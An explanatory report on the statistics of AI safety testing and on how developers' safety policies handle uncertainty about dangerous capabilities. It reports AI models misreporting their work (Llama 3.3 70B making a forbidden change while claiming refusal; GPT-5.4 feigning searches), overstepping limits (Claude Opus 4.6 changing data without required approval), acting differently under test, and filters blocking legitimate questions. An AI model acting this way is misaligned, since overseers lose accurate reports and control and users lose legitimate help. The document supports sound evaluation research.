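A clean result applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and a second test set, HarmBench, with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. But most of those users were not trying to cause harm, so the comparison doesn't show whether the test prompts resemble requests from people who are.

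Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change how often a model responds harmfully. Angell and colleagues used an AI model to reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models they were testing. They estimated that Phi-4, a small open model, would respond harmfully about once in a million times when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For the riskiest rewording of that request, the estimate was 19%. A tester who tried only the original wording would almost certainly have seen no harmful outputs.

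Developers can make tests more realistic by using real conversations. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had a newer model write the next reply. Another AI model then checked the replies for misbehavior. Across four releases, they analyzed about 1.3 million conversations, far more than the practical limit of 100,000 prompts that Kaur assumed.

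For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior and compared them with the actual rates after release. Most forecasts across the releases were within a factor of five. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT system.

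Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were not significantly better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They did better for misbehavior whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where developers most need a forecast. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested.

### Tasks that fail only sometimes

A model can do a task safely once and cause damage the next time. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) tested nine models on 20 tasks in simulated business software, with 2,128 runs in all. After each run, a program compared the database with its original state to check whether the model had caused damage, such as deleting records unrelated to the task.

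In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to stop because a change needed a board's approval, but it caused damage in 5 of 32 runs. A tester who ran the task once would have had an 84% chance of seeing no damage. To reduce that chance to 5%, the tester would need about 18 runs. The confidence interval for the damage rate is 5% to 33%, so the tester might need as few as 8 runs or as many as about 55.

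In the first group of models, Khurdi found 13 combinations of model and task that caused damage at least once. On average, a single run would have missed the damage 80% of the time. For three models that Khurdi set aside until the analysis plan was final, the figure was 57.5%, but it came from five combinations, fewer than the minimum of eight in the plan.

These percentages cover only combinations already known to cause damage, on tasks Khurdi designed so that damage would be neither very rare nor certain. They therefore don't show how often single-run tests miss damage in general. The study's title is also stronger than its evidence. None of the five combinations in the second group caused damage on every run, but by the arithmetic behind the rule of three, up to 45% of such combinations could.

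Testers also have to check what a model did, because its messages may be wrong. In the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs while writing that it had refused, so anyone who read only its messages would have recorded those runs as safe.

Chatbot answers vary in the same way. When Angell and colleagues sampled one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. A popular model's users may together ask the same question that many times.

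### Positive controls

Testers can check whether a test would have found a harm by running it on a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous ability or harmful behavior. If the test finds nothing in that model either, a clean result for a new model is no evidence that the new model is safe.

Kaur shows how to use a positive control to calculate a likelihood ratio. Let q₁ be the chance that the test finds harm in a dangerous model, and q₀ the chance that it finds harm in an acceptable one. A clean result is then (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁) times as probable from an acceptable model as from a dangerous one.

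Suppose an expert tester tries to get harmful help from a model, adapting each prompt to the last answer. If the expert succeeds with 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, the expert's failure favors the model being acceptable by 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1. It would take about 4,400 AdvBench-style prompts with no harmful outputs to favor a harmful-output rate of 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000 as strongly. But if the expert also succeeds with 85% of acceptable models, the ratio falls to 0.15/0.1, or 1.5 to 1, even though the success rate against dangerous models is still 90%.

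These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. The positive control provides an estimate of q₁, but estimating q₀ requires models that testers already know to be acceptable. Testers could also easily exaggerate the strength of their evidence by counting every prompt separately, because when an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the previous answer, they form a single trial.

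According to Kaur, AI companies routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never publish how often their tests succeed on them. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials.

Software testers use positive controls for the same reason. *Doc2Harness* (2026), a benchmark for the software that connects AI coding agents to their tools, includes a test that passes if the contents of a file outside the agent's workspace never reach the model. The test would also pass if the file were unreadable, whether or not the software protected it. The positive control therefore opens the same file with a different tool, and the benchmark records the test as a failure if the file can't be opened.

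A positive control can mislead if its ability is easier to bring out than the new model's. Testers might find the ability in the control with a few simple prompts, then miss it in the new model because that model needs more time or better tools to show it.

### Rates and abilities

How often a model does something harmful is a separate question from whether it can. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes a system's capabilities from its propensity to use them. A chatbot that refuses 10,000 requests to write malicious code has a low failure rate on those requests, but it may still be able to write the code. More refusals wouldn't rule out that ability, though one confirmed success would demonstrate it.

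To find out whether a model has an ability, testers try to get its best performance, which is called elicitation. They may remove its refusals, give it tools or let it work for longer. If they do too little elicitation, the model can fail at tasks it is capable of.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mostly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), studied one common limit on elicitation. Testers usually cap the number of tokens (small pieces of text) that a model can read and write during a task. The team raised these caps to between 10 and 1,000 times their usual level. Scores improved substantially on several benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and hacking, and newer models usually scored higher than older ones under the higher caps.

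AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of its short hacking tasks were solved only when models had budgets of at least 10 million tokens. No model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens in a longer test, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

More attempts would not solve this problem. Suppose testers run the simulated attack 10,000 times, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens each, and every attempt fails. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the success rate. That bound may be correct for attempts under that cap, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who can pay for 30 million tokens.

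If a model's score is still rising at the cap, AISI treats the score as a minimum. A score that has leveled off is better evidence of a real limit, as on the medical benchmark HealthBench, where every model stopped improving within the usual budget. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that scores can also level off because of time limits or too few retries.

Tests can also be easier than real conditions. In the hacking tests, models learned whether they had succeeded and could keep trying. An attacker would often get similar feedback from the target computer, but someone following a model's biology advice might wait weeks to learn whether it was right.

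It is also unclear how much elicitation is enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that testers can always find some way to improve a model's performance. They could put in more effort than any likely attacker, but the paper considers this probably too conservative and leaves the question open. Testers can at least report what they tried. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities that doesn't describe the elicitation is only a claim about one test setup.

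### Forecasting rare failures

Testers can learn more from a test with no harmful outputs by estimating each prompt's probability of producing one. Two prompts may both produce a refusal when testers try them once, but one might produce a harmful answer once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast failures in much larger sets of prompts.

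Their method extrapolates from the ten prompts most likely to produce a harmful answer. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4, and the method assumes it will halve again with each tenfold increase in prompts. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts would then have a 1 in 100 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 would have a 1 in 10 chance. A test of 1,000 prompts could easily produce no harmful answers and still be used to predict these risks.

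Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 90,000 prompts, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their tests of this kind, they underestimated the risk 34% of the time. For most of the misuse tests, they measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes much less computation than sampling many answers but misses other answers that give the same information. They also assumed that users would send the same kinds of prompts as testers, and they never forecast for more than about 1,000 times as many prompts as they tested.

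Angell and colleagues address the first of these limitations by estimating the chance of any harmful answer. They alter a model's internal activity to make it unsafe, sample answers from the altered version and correct for the change. If the altered version gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, that answer counts as only one thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate failure rates of around 0.01%, whereas 500 ordinary samples with no harmful answers give an upper bound of only 0.6%. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers often lack.

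Yang and colleagues estimated the rates of events as rare as one in a billion by adjusting a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, to make the events more common. Checking the estimates required many samples, so they used only small models, including GPT-2, and simple events, such as the appearance of a particular word. For GPT-2 events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16.

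In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the rate of a rare behavior using only a model's answers. They look for prompts that produce unusually long answers, then search among similar prompts for even longer ones. If one prompt in ten passes each of three stages, the overall rate is 1 in 1,000. They applied the method to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. But their prompts were artificial, and they caution that the results do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use. The study also measured very long answers, which are costly rather than dangerous.

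*PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark, compares methods for producing realistic examples of rare behavior. None of the earlier training methods it tested did better than a simple baseline, which collects examples through ordinary sampling and trains the model on them. If a failure occurs once in 10 million answers, testers using ordinary sampling would need about 10 million answers to expect one example.

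## Do AI safety policies require developers to rule out danger?

Some AI safety policies have required a developer to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability or else treat it as if it had one. Anthropic followed such a rule in May 2025, when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model needed them. Its December 2026 policy relies more on written arguments that risk is low and rarely quantifies that risk. No AI rule described here has the main features of the FDA's margin for diabetes drugs, a numerical limit on the upper bound that the regulator set in advance.

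As in drug trials, a weak test is convenient for a developer that only has to report the dangers it finds. If the developer has to rule out danger above a stated level, a weak test is not enough, and it has to keep testing or add safeguards.

### Anthropic's rule in 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger protections. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had to show that each new model was far enough below the thresholds. If it could not show this, it had to treat the model as though it had passed them.

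This put the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety margin does for a drug company, but the consequences of failure were milder. A drug that misses its margin may not reach patients, whereas Anthropic could still release the model with stronger safeguards after checking that the model did not need an even higher level of protection.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of test. A rule-out test is meant to be easy enough that a model that does badly on it can't have the dangerous capability. A rule-in test is hard enough that success suggests the model does have it. The table compares five of the biology results with Anthropic's limits for ruling out danger.

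| Test | Result needed to rule out danger | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial in planning a biological attack | 2.8 times or less | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| First long virology task | Below 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Second long virology task | Below 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Virology questions with images | Below the experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on fewer than 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

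Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the dangerous capability in Opus 4 and applied a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TIME (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under the weaker Level 2 protections, although it missed the rule-out limit on the same three tests as Opus 4. On the virology tasks, Anthropic reasoned that Sonnet 4 remained below the rule-in limit of 0.80. But a score between the two limits does not rule anything out, and according to the system card, such scores require further evaluation. Anthropic also had other evidence, including outside experts who found Sonnet 4 about as capable as an earlier model. The decision may have been right, but it rested on an overall judgment and not on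 the limits alone.

### The published limits on uplift

For the uplift trial, Anthropic judged that an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk, while 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable. Participants' plans scored an average of 25% ± 13% without AI, 63% ± 13% with Opus 4 and 42% ± 11% with Sonnet 4.

Anthropic compared its estimates of uplift with the limit. A non-inferiority test would instead compare the upper bounds of their confidence intervals. Those bounds depend on what "±" means, which the system card does not define. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for three possible meanings, assuming nine people per group.

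| Meaning of "±" | Uplift with Opus 4 | Uplift with Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of individual scores | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| 95% confidence interval for the average | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

Opus 4's upper bound is above the 2.8 limit in every row, so the model would have failed a non-inferiority test even though its estimate of 2.53 was below the limit. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion without an interval, by judging that 2.53 was too close to 2.8. Sonnet 4 would have passed only if "±" is the standard deviation.

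The upper limit of 5 may have been impossible to reach. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that five times a score of 25% is 125%. If scores can't exceed 100%, the greatest possible uplift in this trial was 4 times. Anthropic also offered an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two average scores, it was also impossible to reach, since the difference could be at most 0.75.

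Ho and Berg add that readers can't tell where the limits came from. Anthropic attributes them to its own threat analysis and has not published the scoring rubric. Some secrecy is reasonable when a rubric might help an attacker, but explaining the range of possible scores would not have been dangerous. The system card also presents the limits alongside the results, so it doesn't show that Anthropic chose them before the trial.

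### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and official rules

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on the web. It treated the system as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the matching safeguards. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had defined "High" capability a few months earlier as the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, but it had not put a number on "meaningful."

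Google DeepMind's safety framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without additional protections. As an early warning, its testers set lower alert thresholds that a model should reach first. In August 2025, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which does not mean that it had reached the critical level. The gap between the two gives the company time to respond and allows for some error in the tests. This approach works only if the gap is larger than the error, which is hard to check when the critical level is described in words.

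These policies cover only companies that adopt them. Ho and Berg looked at eight developers in June 2025 and found no published information on biological risk tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Anthropic had reported ten such tests for Opus 4, and OpenAI four for o3 and o4-mini. Multiple-choice and similar automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Leading models already scored nearly perfectly on most public tests of this type. Ho and Berg consider a low score good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score ambiguous, so these tests had lost most of their power to rule out danger.

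The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than the company policies in one respect. Developers that sign it agree to define measurable levels of risk in advance and to apply a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to account for limitations of the tests, such as too little effort to elicit the model's capabilities, and for improvements in the model after testing. Signatories also agree to run rigorous evaluations with valid, reproducible results. However, the code doesn't specify how large the margin must be, and each developer proposes its own levels of risk.

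The US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued draft advice on automated AI tests in January 2026, which recommends that testers quantify and report statistical uncertainty. Following this advice would have made clear what "±" meant in Anthropic's trial. However, the advice is voluntary, and it covers how to report results without setting an acceptable level of danger.

### What changed by late 2026

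Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was stricter than the one it used for Opus 4. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The policy also specified tests in advance and required a sixfold buffer, so that a model would still be below the dangerous level if developers scaled it up considerably.

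Anthropic dropped the preset tests and the sixfold buffer in October 2024, explaining that preset tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that nobody could yet predict how large a buffer should be. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques.

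A larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of the policy and described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

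Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. It separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as those it gave Opus 4. It therefore no longer has to settle whether each model has the dangerous capability before deciding on these safeguards, but it is harder to determine whether the safeguards work.

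The policy recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It does not define "strong" or "significantly" in numbers. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not commit to following all the industry recommendations on its own.

The policy does give a number for one threshold, which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. One way to reach it is for AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, probably because of automated research. If models' effective computing power had been growing ninefold a year, doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth in a year, as much as in two years before.

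Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July 2026. In July it specified that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It reasoned that a steady trend might continue. That argument is sensible, but a margin is fixed in advance partly to stop a company from changing the limit as its product approaches it.

The revision did not keep Anthropic below the threshold for long. According to a November 10 company filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic judged that this model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain." The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected progress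 as well as observed progress. Drug regulators rarely have reason to act on a product that does not exist yet, but AI models improve so quickly that waiting for a test result could mean acting too late.

Other recent documents also depend on judgment more than on numerical limits:

- Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, builds its case from a series of claims, such as that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities." It also lists ways the claims could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.
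- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This saves work, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

### How the rules compare with a drug margin

| Rule | Is the limit a number? | Set in advance? | Does uncertainty count against the developer? | Who chose the limit? |
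|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA margin for diabetes drugs, 2008 | Yes, 1.3 or 1.8 | Yes | Yes, through the upper bound | Regulator |
| Anthropic's uplift trial, 2025 | Yes, 2.8 | Unclear | Yes, but by judgment | Company |
| OpenAI's "High" capability, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes, in the case of ChatGPT agent | Company |
| Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, 2025 | Not for the critical level | Yes | Partly, through the gap below the critical level | Company |
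| EU code of practice, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes, through a safety margin | Company, under EU supervision |
| Anthropic's policy, late 2026 | Only for AI research | Yes, but revised twice in 2026 | Partly, because the argument must be "strong" | Company |

The most important difference is in the last column. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and another company official decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers models past the AI research threshold and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk, or when a trust that helps oversee the company requests one. Ho and Berg note that developers have an incentive to test too little or underreport what they find, because evidence of danger brings costly restrictions. Drug companies have the same incentive when they study harms, which is one reason regulators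 set the margins for them.

### The case for precaution

In *The Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) summarized the views of more than 100 participants at an AI safety conference. They wrote that "current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability" or behavior. In one of their examples, researchers discovered only after an AI system's release that it consistently gave bomb-building instructions when people asked in Morse code.

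This is a little too strong as a general statement, because a model that fails easy versions of a task is very unlikely to manage the hard ones. In 2025, Anthropic was confident that Opus 4 could not substantially help a state weapons program, but it could not rule out that the model would help novices. Tests are least able to rule out a capability when a model is close to having it, which is when the answer matters most.

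If tests can't show whether a model has a dangerous capability, a developer can still compare the consequences of omitting safeguards that are needed and adding ones that aren't. Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, L the loss that safeguards would prevent if it does, and C the cost of the safeguards. The safeguards are worth having if p × L is greater than C, or equivalently if p is greater than C/L.

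For a catastrophe, L may be enormous. If L is 1,000 times C, safeguards are worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above 0.1%. Someone who starts with a 5% probability of danger and then sees a reassuring test with a likelihood ratio of 10 should lower it to about 0.5%, which is still five times the threshold. By this reasoning, a developer can justify safeguards without showing that the model is dangerous, and even fairly good evidence of safety may not be enough to justify removing them.

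Precaution is also easier to defend when it is reversible. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* says the company could remove or adjust the safeguards on Opus 4 if further tests showed that the model did not need them. Nobody can take back dangerous help a model has already given. Anthropic also wanted to practice using the safeguards before they became essential. Ho and Berg, who were skeptical of many of the tests, thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified.

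### The case against

Even narrow safeguards have drawbacks. Those on Opus 4 targeted extended help with weapons, but Anthropic acknowledged that they needed extra computing power and might sometimes block legitimate questions. A filter can block far more legitimate questions than dangerous ones. Suppose one in every million biology questions comes from someone planning an attack, and a filter blocks 99% of those questions and 0.1% of the others. It will block about 1,000 legitimate questions for each dangerous one. Many would come from students and researchers, and some of their work could save lives. These losses are hard to see, as they were for the smokers who avoided varenicline because of its warning.

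Song and colleagues describe the choice as an "evidence dilemma." Early precautions may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for clear evidence can leave society unprepared. They suggest that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins. Precise tests would therefore also help developers of safe models, just as a large trial helps the maker of a harmless drug meet its margin.

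A strict rule-out requirement can also stop being useful for distinguishing between models. If every advanced model fails because the tests are imprecise, they all get the same safeguards, and the public learns little about any one model from its failure. Anthropic found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act.

Anthropic's main argument for loosening its commitments was that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the world could become less safe. This could be true, but every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and a company that wants to keep selling its models has an obvious reason to find it persuasive. Anthropic also acted alone despite this argument in November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures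 could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

Competition is a better reason to hold all developers to the same rules than to weaken the rules. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. To work like the margin in a drug trial, such a law would also need someone other than the developer to decide, before the results are in, how much uplift is too much.
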